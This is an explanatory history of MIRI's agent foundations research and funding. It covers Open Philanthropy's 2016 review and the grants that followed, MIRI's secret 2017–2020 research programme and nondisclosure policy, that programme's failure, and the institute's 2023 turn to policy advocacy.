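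## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review and the funding that followed

A shortage of money can't explain why agent foundations shrank inside MIRI, at least before 2021. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, examined MIRI's research in detail and came away mostly unconvinced, but it awarded MIRI more than $14 million over the next four years.

### How the review worked

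Open Philanthropy found MIRI unusually hard to judge. MIRI stood outside mainstream academia and its problems often belonged to no academic subfield, so few people clearly had the background to say whether the research was any good. The funder therefore asked MIRI for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on software that reasons about proofs in its own logic.
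- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy, on a Bayesian way of thinking about approximate answers to hard computations.
- *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements in a way that respects the logical links between them.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, on learning to predict computations whose results arrive later and later.
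- Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

All five papers were on highly reliable agent design. The HOL paper was about Vingean reflection and the other four were about logical uncertainty, so the review covered almost no decision theory.

The sample also leaned towards newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what one more hire would be likely to contribute, and to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers.

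The four technical advisors who took part were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each written paper. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. It found only one outsider with the right background for the HOL paper, and two for each of the other three. Logical induction, the result MIRI was proudest of, got the least scrutiny. No outsider saw it because MIRI had asked for confidentiality, and Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it after hearing a presentation.

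Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, especially how it was supposed to make advanced AI safer. At the end, the advisors met for a day with Dewey; Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation; and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy.

### What the reviewers found

The review tried to answer two questions: whether the agenda mattered for AI risk, and how much progress MIRI had made on it.

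Open Philanthropy's advisors generally didn't think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial, though some thought solutions would be useful but hard to get. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years, or by 2036. Deep learning has produced today's leading AI systems, so that scenario looks more likely now than it did in 2016.

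Reviewers inside and outside Open Philanthropy found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisors compared the output they had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would do considerably better. That is a harsh verdict on an organisation that spent $1.65 million in 2015, although it had produced more than the five results reviewed.

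The HOL paper was the exception. Suppose a program may replace itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Because of the trust problem of Vingean reflection, the program can't simply declare its own logic sound and accept any proof in it. Fallenstein and Kumar work around this by requiring one extra assumption for each level of trust, where the assumptions say that certain enormous sets exist. If a statement is provable in the inner copy of the logic with *n* such sets, then it is true, provided that *n* + 1 of them exist. A program that starts with enough assumptions can therefore approve a successor with one fewer, which can approve its own successor with one fewer again, and so on.

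In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support a tower of this kind to any height in a general-purpose logic, and guessed that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program and did not seem to have built a working proof checker inside the logic.

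The advisors praised the paper's quality but were not convinced of its relevance. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it less promising than typical safety research, because they expected real AI systems to use logic occasionally, as people do, rather than to rely on proofs. The other thought it about as promising as other safety proposals. They found its assumptions about future AI somewhat less plausible than most, but thought the case for the research would be much stronger if those assumptions held.

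*Inductive Coherence* received worse reviews. The paper describes a program that takes a mathematical statement and a number *n* and returns a probability that converges as *n* grows. The first outside reviewer objected that the running time is doubly exponential in *n*, and that someone who has to stop early probably can't tell how far the current answer is from the final one. The reviewer had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and thought the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The second reviewer wanted natural examples in which the method gives sensible probabilities and older methods don't.

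The advisor who reviewed this paper raised an objection that applies to much of agent foundations. A guarantee about what a system will eventually believe is little help in understanding a system that thinks for a while and then acts. The system could be certain of something false today and still satisfy the definition, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. The advisor preferred work such as double Q-learning. Q-learning, a common method for training AI by reward, tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Double Q-learning corrects this and had already improved the performance of real systems.

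*Asymptotic Convergence* got the worst reviews. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other found gaps in the proof of the main theorem, and guessed that an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write them up correctly. These estimates differ too widely to rely heavily on any one of them, but neither reviewer thought the results were a big step. The second also noted that it is odd to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises only because computing power is limited.

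Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about relevance particularly tentative. Some advisors thought versions of MIRI's approach could be quite valuable if pursued well. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem better than the others. But he had also written a paper with two MIRI researchers the year before, so he was the least independent of the four.

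### MIRI's predictions and Soares's reply

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, to predict them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, published his answers. This is how his odds for the outside reviewers compare with what happened:

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | The one outside reviewer was impressed |
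| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed, counting the advisors' reviews too |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One outsider uninterested, one not very impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both outsiders negative |

Soares expected lukewarm reviews and mostly got them. His least accurate prediction was for the HOL paper, which received a good review that he had given a 10 per cent chance. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anybody called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. The reviewer who found the gaps wrote that the proofs failed to establish the result, but did not call it incorrect. Soares conceded that the proof was a bit lax, and Taylor published clarifications.

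MIRI had also warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made progress. If that's right, the bad reviews are weak evidence that the work was bad. Yudkowsky gave a reason to believe the warning in an email that MIRI shared with Open Philanthropy beforehand. He thought progress in AI safety mostly looks like conceptual clarity, and that the ideas that eventually work will have simple cores that make a reviewer think "Oh I could have thought of that." On this view, reviewers who estimate how long a graduate student would need for a proof will miss most of the value of such ideas.

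This argument has some merit, but it makes MIRI's research very hard to evaluate. A funder can't give money to every group whose work looks easy and whose explanations don't persuade. Even after 100 hours and many conversations with MIRI staff, Dewey remained unconvinced.

Soares had a better argument about the two papers that did worst. He agreed that neither was compelling alone, but said they were interesting because their methods were hard to combine. The method in *Inductive Coherence* respects logic, so that if two statements can't both be true, their probabilities add up to at most one. The method in *Asymptotic Convergence* picks up on patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of pi it gives a distant digit the same chance of being a 3 as of being a 5. A good reasoner should do both, but the simple way of getting either property turned out to be incompatible with the simple way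 of getting the other, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative, but cited logical induction as a reason to be more confident than the reviewers that the earlier papers were steps in the right direction.

Soares also answered the complaint that real AI systems won't be theorem provers, saying he never expected them to be. MIRI used logic because mathematicians already have good tools for stating precise claims about what a program will do. He argued that even if an AI relies on rules of thumb, those rules approximate something, and if that thing wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work very well either. He defended the method's long running times by comparing it with ideals such as AIXI that no computer could run at all, a standard by which even an absurdly slow computable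 method is progress.

Soares thought double Q-learning was worth working on, but he expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to do that kind of research anyway, so MIRI would add less there. He also defended MIRI's odd choice of problems by saying that some deep questions might be badly suited to the usual methods without being especially hard.

He named two underlying disagreements. He thought it was harder than the advisors believed to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and easier than they believed to change, through basic research, what kind of advanced AI comes first. The second belief has held up poorly. Soares and Yudkowsky went on to look for foundations for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn. At the end of 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI (2020), the institute's update for that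 year, that the project had largely failed. The first disagreement is still open, because nobody has yet had to align a system that is smarter than people in every way.

### Why the grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this, mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations. It thought any sum between zero and $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose $500,000 as the best signal of its attitude.

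Few of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI had to do with the merits of agent foundations. It credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was. It thought MIRI drew new people into AI safety without diverting many of them from more useful work, and that the field benefited from having some unusually pessimistic people in it. It also thought MIRI's new machine-learning agenda might turn out better than agent foundations. Finally, it wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the large amount of time they had spent on the review.

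The strongest reason for funding MIRI that concerned its research agenda was that Open Philanthropy might have misjudged the research. It had trouble finding anyone clearly qualified to assess MIRI, and few traditional funders would step in if the research was better than it looked.

Open Philanthropy's other reservations were about MIRI as an organisation, so more theorems would not have resolved them. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment and others afraid of being associated with it. It also worried that nobody at MIRI except Taylor had much hands-on experience of machine learning.

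Open Philanthropy expected to renew MIRI's grant after a year. After two years, it wanted to see a stronger case for agent foundations, impressive results in machine learning, or some other kind of positive impact, and only the first of these required MIRI to work on agent foundations.

There isn't much sign that such a critical public review did lasting damage to MIRI's support from other donors. MIRI's 2016 fundraiser fell $160,000 short of its target, according to *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, but MIRI later made up the difference. Dewey and Beckstead were themselves among the people who recommended MIRI to individual donors.

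### The money after 2016

Open Philanthropy made the following grants for MIRI's general support. Their periods overlap, so the yearly figures don't add up to what MIRI received in any one year.

| Awarded | Sum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 |
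| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 |
| Total | $14,606,250 | | |

The 2017 grant was larger and came sooner than Open Philanthropy had planned. Open Philanthropy explained that it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher who cared about AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in the field, and was rated outstanding by at least one of its close advisors. It had previously found nobody with all these qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

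Open Philanthropy wrote that it wouldn't normally make such a grant to a lab on the basis of one enthusiastic reviewer alone, and on balance its advisors still left it sceptical. But the review convinced it that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from everything else in the field. Dewey, writing in the same year, put the chance that highly reliable agent design would be very helpful at around 10 per cent. That is a good reason to fund a dozen theorists but a much weaker reason to want them to make up half the field, which Open Philanthropy never argued for.

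The 2017 grant also makes the 2016 refusal look less important. If Open Philanthropy had chosen the larger option, MIRI would have received $3 million over two years. Instead, Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 for the first year and then a grant worth $1.25 million a year, close to the $1.5 million a year it had turned down. By this rough estimate, the refusal cost MIRI about $1.25 million, enough to pay several researchers for a year or two but too little to decide the future of the field.

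Open Philanthropy, MIRI's main funder, did not attribute its later increases to a new assessment of agent foundations either. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and that its Committee for Effective Altruism Support had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.) Open Philanthropy increased that award in November 2019. It gave the same explanation, almost word for word, for the 2020 grant, which was nearly three times as large.

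Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists $6,243,750 of the 2020 grant as its own in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020). The remaining $1.46 million was supposed to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. MIRI (2020) explained in a note to its announcement that Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership and other funders covered the money.

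Including what remained of the 2019 grant, MIRI expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy over 2020 and 2021, about 60 per cent of its predicted budget. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had aimed to cover about half. It also gave MIRI a separate $150,000 grant, unrelated to agent foundations, to help programmers retrain for AI safety.

Other funders gave much less. In 2020 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on the long-term survival of humanity, gave MIRI $903,000. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism managed, gave $100,000. The support MIRI reported for that year totals about $6.4 million, four times its income in 2015.

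### What MIRI spent it on

Nearly all of this was general support, so MIRI could spend it on new priorities as they emerged. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), MIRI told donors that it had begun to explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. By December it had hired its first engineers and planned to double its research team over the next two years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI December 2017 Newsletter* (2017). A year later MIRI (2018) asked donors to help with a budget of $4.4–5.5 million and described the directions it had been "ramping up". MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lists among the new staff Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who was probably not hired mainly to work on agent foundations.

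By 2020 the new directions had been MIRI's largest focus for several years. MIRI kept most of that research private, so outsiders can't work out exactly how much money was left for agent foundations. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. Even if all of the 2015 money went to agent foundations, about 22 per cent of the 2020 budget would have been enough to match it, ignoring inflation.

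MIRI may well have spent as many dollars on agent foundations in 2020 as it had in 2015, even though the subject went from nearly all of its research to a minority of it. Garrabrant, Demski and Kosoy, among others, were still producing agent foundations research that year with MIRI's support. If so, the subject's share of MIRI's research fell because the new money went to other work.

The review seems unlikely to have pushed MIRI away from agent foundations, although Open Philanthropy had made it clear that it would welcome good work in machine learning, and MIRI began to change direction within a year or so. MIRI had announced its machine-learning agenda in May 2016, before the funder published its verdict. The programme MIRI spent heavily on after 2017 was secret research on new foundations for optimisation, which was neither machine learning in the usual sense nor open to outside evaluation,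 and would have been a strange way to please its reviewers.

### After MIRI's growth ended

The 2020 grant was meant to last through 2021. By December 2020 MIRI had lost confidence in its new directions and was rethinking its strategy, so it held no formal fundraiser that winter. It said it would wait to make its case to donors until its plans were more solid.

Other groups announced little funding for agent foundations in the following years. The yearly survey counted $0.76 million for 2023–4, even under a broad definition of agent foundations. That is around a tenth of what MIRI spent in 2020, though much of MIRI's spending went to other things. The learning-theoretic agenda and Dovetail, the two groups closest to MIRI's old programme, together had less than 0.2 per cent of the field's announced funding.

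These figures cover only publicly announced funding, so they leave out private donations and money that researchers had saved from earlier grants. But even if the true sum for agent foundations were five times larger and the figure for the rest of the field were exactly right, agent foundations' share would still be under 4 per cent.

The researchers who left when MIRI ended its agent foundations work had to find their own funding. Several of them helped set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) as a possible new home, and it applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to an organiser, it received only relatively small amounts, and it still looked as though researchers would have to apply for funding individually.

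Theorists who apply alone are in a worse position than MIRI was, and not only because the sums are smaller. Open Philanthropy doubted agent foundations in 2016 but funded MIRI anyway, for its early writing on alignment, its unusual perspective and the people it attracted. MIRI could then spend the money on theorems that its funder didn't much believe in. An individual theorist has no such record and has to convince a funder that the theorems themselves are worth funding, which MIRI failed to do in 2016.

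## MIRI's new research programme, its secrecy and its withdrawal, 2017–2024

MIRI spent much of the money it raised after 2016 on a research programme that outsiders know little about beyond its aims. The programme grew out of separate ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had started work on a forerunner around 2015, when nobody at MIRI knew whether her intuitions were sound. By late 2018 the programme had become MIRI's main focus, and some of her colleagues hoped it might eventually let them tackle every basic problem in aligning an AI that performs limited tasks. Agent foundations research continued alongside it.

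### An alternative to gradient descent

In gradient descent, engineers measure how far a neural network's answers are from the right ones, adjust the network's numbers slightly to shrink the error, and repeat this a very large number of times. The method works on a very wide range of tasks, but nobody decides how the network will get its answers internally. Nate Soares compared this to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. He worried that training an AI to pursue some goal could similarly produce an AI with different goals that merely happened to fit the intended one during training.

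MIRI wanted a method of optimisation that would apply as widely as gradient descent but that people could understand and aim from the start. It didn't have to be as fast or as easy to use as ordinary machine learning. Soares wrote that it wouldn't be classifying images of cats anytime soon, and guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in it. MIRI also looked for parts of thinking that a machine could carry out transparently. Early AI programs were transparent because they handled symbols using explicit rules that anyone could read, but MIRI didn't want to go back to such programs. It also wanted to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software. One question it used to attract recruits was whether there is a loophole-free way to limit the amount of optimisation inside an optimiser.

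Soares thought the alternative of making existing AI systems more robust wouldn't be enough. Even after major progress on robustness, he expected an advanced AI built on similar principles to be too opaque to align in practice.

MIRI's programmers wrote much of their code in Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory. In a typed programming language, each piece of a program has a type, which describes what it takes in and gives out, and the compiler rejects programs whose pieces don't fit together. In type theory, some types also express mathematical statements, and writing a program of such a type proves the statement. Soares thought the new research gave clearer signs of where to go next than agent foundations did, and the programmers could always check whether their code compiled or whether they had a proof.

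The programme also changed whom MIRI could hire. Until then, Soares wrote, MIRI had only known how to speed up its research by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician whose research taste very closely matched its own. Now it could use engineers at about the level of a top Google programmer, and it didn't require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience. This probably explains much of why the new programme overtook agent foundations inside MIRI, since donations were growing and the new programme could take on far more people.

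In *On MIRI's new research directions*, Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where two readers questioned the plan itself. Charlie Steiner argued that any system that can recognise cats or play Go has to be very complicated, and he doubted that building it differently would change this. The best he could imagine was to split the complexity into reusable units about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them. John Maxwell thought MIRI was using "optimization" in two senses that have little in common. One, the usual sense in machine learning, is finding the values that maximise or minimise a function. The other is an agent pushing the world towards what it prefers. If he's right, a transparent replacement for gradient descent would not by itself show how to build an agent with the right goals. MIRI may have had good answers to both readers, but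 it had decided not to publish the technical details.

### Agent foundations alongside it

Soares called embedded agency "a major focus" in 2018. Research on it sometimes helped research on the new directions, and vice versa. While working mainly on the new directions, Soares stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, which is about how an agent can trust successors that reason the way it does.

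Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, forecast at the start of 2018 how much progress each part of it would make that year. In its review of the year, MIRI listed his forecasts beside his scores for the work it had published. On his scale, 1 means limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

| Area | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models (how an agent can model a world that contains it) | 3 | 1 |
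| Robust delegation (how an agent can trust its successors and helpers) | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The public work fell short of Garrabrant's forecasts in three of the five areas and exceeded them in none. But the scores depended as much on what MIRI published as on what it found. More of the year's research stayed private than Garrabrant had expected, and MIRI warned that the scores were not a good guide to its overall progress. It made no forecasts for 2019 because it couldn't predict what it would disclose. From 2018 onwards, outsiders could therefore follow the progress of agent foundations inside MIRI little better than that of the new programme.

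### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

MIRI had been cautious about publishing before. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled that it had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Still, publishing was the normal thing to do with a finished result. Under the policy that MIRI announced in November 2018, most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Soares gave five reasons:

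1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster.
2. Half-confused thoughts are not much use to other people. Most scientists did better to wait for Maxwell's equations than to read Faraday's notebooks.
3. Researchers reach the important insights sooner if they don't have to explain themselves or justify their intuitions to a wide audience.
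4. Insights about alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and researchers think more freely when they don't have to worry about this.
5. Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, it helped to settle the matter before publishing a result rather than before telling a colleague about it.

The first three are reasons not to spend time writing papers. Only the worry about capabilities is a reason to keep a result secret even if publishing it took no effort, so the case for the policy depends heavily on how serious that worry is.

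Soares explained it with two examples from mathematics. The first is interval arithmetic. Computers usually round numbers, and the rounding errors can build up unnoticed. Interval arithmetic instead keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number. If a number lies between 1.9 and 2.1, for example, the method gives bounds of 1.378 and 1.450 for its square root. Interval arithmetic took careful thought to invent, but it doesn't speed up any calculation. It only assures users that the error is no bigger than they think. Soares argued that if MIRI's insights turned out to be like this, it should spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt them.

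His other example is probability theory. It can't pick out cat pictures by itself, and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. But researchers discovered machine learning largely through probability and statistics, and they still think about their algorithms in those terms. A good theory of optimisation that people can aim might likewise lead to new ways of building powerful AI, including AI that nobody can aim. Soares thought it was very hard to predict which example a new idea would resemble, because the consequences can take years to appear. He therefore favoured delaying publication, perhaps for a very long time.

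Logical induction is the obvious test of MIRI's caution, since MIRI had worried about it and then released it. Two years later, according to Soares, machine-learning researchers weren't using it. That is some evidence that MIRI was too careful, though it took much longer than two years to get from probability theory to neural networks.

Soares conceded that the argument for secrecy is weaker if powerful AI is close, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to affect capabilities and most of their value would lie in applying them directly to deep learning. He kept the policy because MIRI's staff disagreed about how long powerful AI would take, and he didn't want a plan that was safe only if it came soon. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across the board, was nine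 years away. By MIRI's own reasoning, the case for secrecy was weaker by then than it had been in 2018.

The claim about thinking more freely came from experience. Soares reported that many researchers, himself included, shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to think through. MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that no idea would leave without a long, irritating procedure and everyone's active support. People said their brainstorming went further there. Soares concluded that researchers who look only for ideas they can share with everybody also rule out all the ideas that are only probably safe, which might include the ones MIRI needed.

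This is plausible, but the evidence consists of researchers' own impressions, and people can feel more productive than they are. But David Manheim, commenting on LessWrong, said biosecurity researchers face the same problem, because talking publicly about how to prevent an attack could give attackers ideas. He thought that having to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses was a real drawback. Ben Pace, another commenter, was persuaded by MIRI's point about focus. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that working in isolation from 1945 to 1948 had taught him to go his own way rather than follow a consensus.

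The policy reflected Soares's view of how conceptual progress happens. He believed that people can clear up some confusions only after clearing up others, and that conceptual breakthroughs regularly come from small groups and spread quickly once the ideas are clear. He also believed that most work motivated by the risks of AGI already went into outreach and field-building, so MIRI would do better to work on the problem itself.

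### Five costs and what became of them

Soares also listed five ways secrecy would make MIRI's work harder. He expected these difficulties to be substantial, and they were the reason MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier.

He expected more trouble attracting new researchers and judging their ability. To partly compensate, MIRI relied on meeting people in person. Its eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018 led to one full-time hire and four internships that year. MIRI had aimed to hire ten researchers by the end of 2019. When it published its review of 2018, it had hired three and expected to reach six to eight, though it thought nine or ten was still possible. The policy was too new to explain much of the expected shortfall.

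Secrecy may have done more harm to the wider field than to MIRI's own hiring. Donald Hobson, another LessWrong commenter, worried about bright young people who might join MIRI in five years. They would normally start by reading its existing work, partly to see whether they were suited to it, and would arrive having thought along the right lines for years. He suggested that MIRI put even rough scraps online once it was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would read them. Pace, who thought the policy sensible for research, called it "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field of AI alignment. If MIRI hid its best work, agent foundations would also look less productive than it was, and newcomers would have less reason to choose it over other alignment research.

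MIRI would also do less to speed up other people's research. This didn't worry Soares much, because most people in the field looked at MIRI "kind of funny" when it got excited about things like logical induction, and even those who had read its papers often misunderstood why it had written them. One defender of MIRI remembered the stack of formal papers it had prepared for a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, in case a new field sprang up around them, and said that nobody had really read or built on them. But Soares agreed that the policy would hurt the few outsiders who worked on similar problems, such as Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems that limit their own impact. Turner understood MIRI's reasons but said it would be frustrating to end up duplicating what it already knew. Maxwell saw a possible advantage in duplication. He cited an account of NASA having three teams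 write the same software independently and letting the versions vote, because all three are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Separate alignment teams might protect against errors in the same way, but only if they eventually compare their results.

The third drawback of secrecy was losing criticism and ideas from outsiders. In 2019 two academic philosophers published critiques of functional decision theory, which MIRI had developed. One sympathetic reader thought the philosophers had missed the point of the theory but had shown that MIRI's researchers misunderstood the academic work they were arguing against. He suspected that secrecy had worsened MIRI's isolation. But MIRI had never had much outside criticism to lose. Hardly anyone in universities or companies had engaged with its work when it was public, and the few who did, such as Paul Christiano, mostly told MIRI that they didn't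 see why the work would succeed.

One enthusiastic outside review of logical induction helped persuade Open Philanthropy to make its larger grant to MIRI in 2017. The reviewer could judge the result because MIRI had released it. Under MIRI's later secrecy policy, it might well have stayed private.

MIRI expected secrecy to make fundraising harder, and outsiders criticised it most on this point. One analyst, who wrote yearly reviews of AI safety groups for donors, complained in 2018 that MIRI had published essentially nothing that year, apart from a few pieces such as the one on embedded agency. He agreed that some research might have to stay secret, and that donors who insist on seeing everything would push researchers into revealing dangerous ideas. But a group that keeps its work secret may also have produced nothing worth publishing, or may enjoy believing that it has exciting secrets.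 He suggested letting a few large donors see the research and vouch for it. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI funded and who continued to publish nearly all of it, replied that donors could judge an organisation by its public output even if that wasn't all of its output, which is a fair standard but favours groups that publish more.

Secrecy doesn't seem to have cost MIRI much money. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in 2020, more than a year after the policy began. The effect on individual giving is unclear. MIRI had 16 per cent fewer donors in 2018 than in 2017, and 27 per cent fewer new ones, but it only announced the policy in November 2018, and a cryptocurrency boom had made 2017 an unusually good year for donations.

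Finally, secrecy caused social and practical problems, which are the hardest of its drawbacks to see from outside. One was that anyone who wanted to work on the most exciting projects had to be in Berkeley.

Soares expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's research considerably, even after accounting for these drawbacks. No one can know how fast the research would have gone in public, but MIRI found the progress it made in secret too slow.

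### The 2020 verdict

MIRI gradually became less satisfied with the programme. It described its progress in 2018 as "steady and significant" but much slower than it would have liked, partly because writing software always takes longer than planned. At the end of 2019 it still reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In December 2020 it published a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

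Soares couldn't say why the programme had failed, but he named three possible causes: mistakes in how MIRI had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject, or flaws in the underlying theory. If MIRI had carried out the work badly, another team could try again with better engineering. If the subject is just very hard, another team would need a lot more time. If the theory was flawed, there would be little point in trying again. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory. Since most of the work was private, outsiders had little basis for judging for themselves, a drawback that Soares hadn't listed.

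Time was a large part of the problem. Soares thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, and that a project that moved too slowly should be dropped for one with a real chance of influencing the first AGI systems. The pandemic probably brought the decision forward. MIRI's researchers had left Berkeley in March 2020, and many of them spent the year living and working together in the countryside. They felt they got feedback faster there and changed course more often. MIRI called abandoning the 2017 directions the biggest of those changes.

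Some of the programme's staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the programme, and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI considered hosting many different approaches, committing to a completely new one, or carrying some of the old ideas into a new plan. It was no more optimistic about other researchers' alignment work, and it warned that its next project probably wouldn't resemble anything popular elsewhere.

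Soares's phrase "largely failed" referred to the programme that began in 2017, though people have often read it as a verdict on agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI described two new pieces of agent foundations research, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public work of the year. MIRI staff also told people who had misread the statement that the institute was scaling back the new directions and still pursuing agent foundations. The misreading is easy to make because the 2017 programme arguably counts as agent foundations in the broad sense.

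The failure is still some evidence about agent foundations. Soares had written in 2018 that anyone who wasn't excited about logical induction or functional decision theory probably wouldn't be excited about the new work either, so the new work and agent foundations shared a way of thinking about the problem. If that way of thinking caused the failure, agent foundations has the same flaw. But two of the three possible causes have nothing to do with the theory, and a software project taking too long doesn't refute decision theory. The failure is stronger evidence that even talented and well-funded people with this outlook make slow progress, which matters a lot if AI is advancing quickly.

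### The turn to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. It continued to support agent foundations and the remains of the 2017 programme on a smaller scale, while its leaders spent much of their time explaining their views and debating other alignment researchers. They were extremely pessimistic, and late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". MIRI's policy was to help fund any idea that offered even a little hope, and to commit all its resources to an idea that offered a significant amount, as it had done in 2017. Several ideas were hopeful enough to help fund, but MIRI found none that justified a full commitment.

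During this time agent foundations had no special status at MIRI. Researchers could pursue it if they wanted to, and MIRI thought it worth funding, but its leaders didn't expect it to solve the alignment problem and had stopped backing it well before the funding ended.

In 2023 MIRI changed its goal to getting governments to agree to stop progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood far better what it was doing. It planned to persuade the public and policymakers to support this, and it ranked research below policy and communications. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its first in almost two years, explained that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement. Malo Bourgon, previously its chief operating officer, became chief executive.

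Two developments had changed MIRI's mind. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which made it more plausible that companies could build dangerous AI with few or no further algorithmic discoveries. People outside the field also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* in March 2023 drew the most traffic on the magazine's site for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, spoke publicly about the risk, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI still thought that its policy work would very probably fail, but it considered everything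 else even less likely to succeed.

This almost completely reversed MIRI's position of five years earlier, when Soares had written that it was "simply and only" trying to make research progress and that its comparative advantage did not lie in outreach. Both positions follow from the same worry about time. In 2018 MIRI thought a small group had just enough time to work out the theory if nobody disturbed them. By 2023 it thought there was too little time and that only governments could provide more.

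One MIRI staff member publicly dissented from the new strategy, accepting a short-term push for regulation but arguing that MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium and long run was research. The staff member thought MIRI should hire more empirical researchers and use its experience with agent foundations to build theoretical frameworks that could support safety standards. They also expected that convincing AI companies and scientists would achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years. Some readers outside MIRI also disagreed with the strategy, and one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from technical research.

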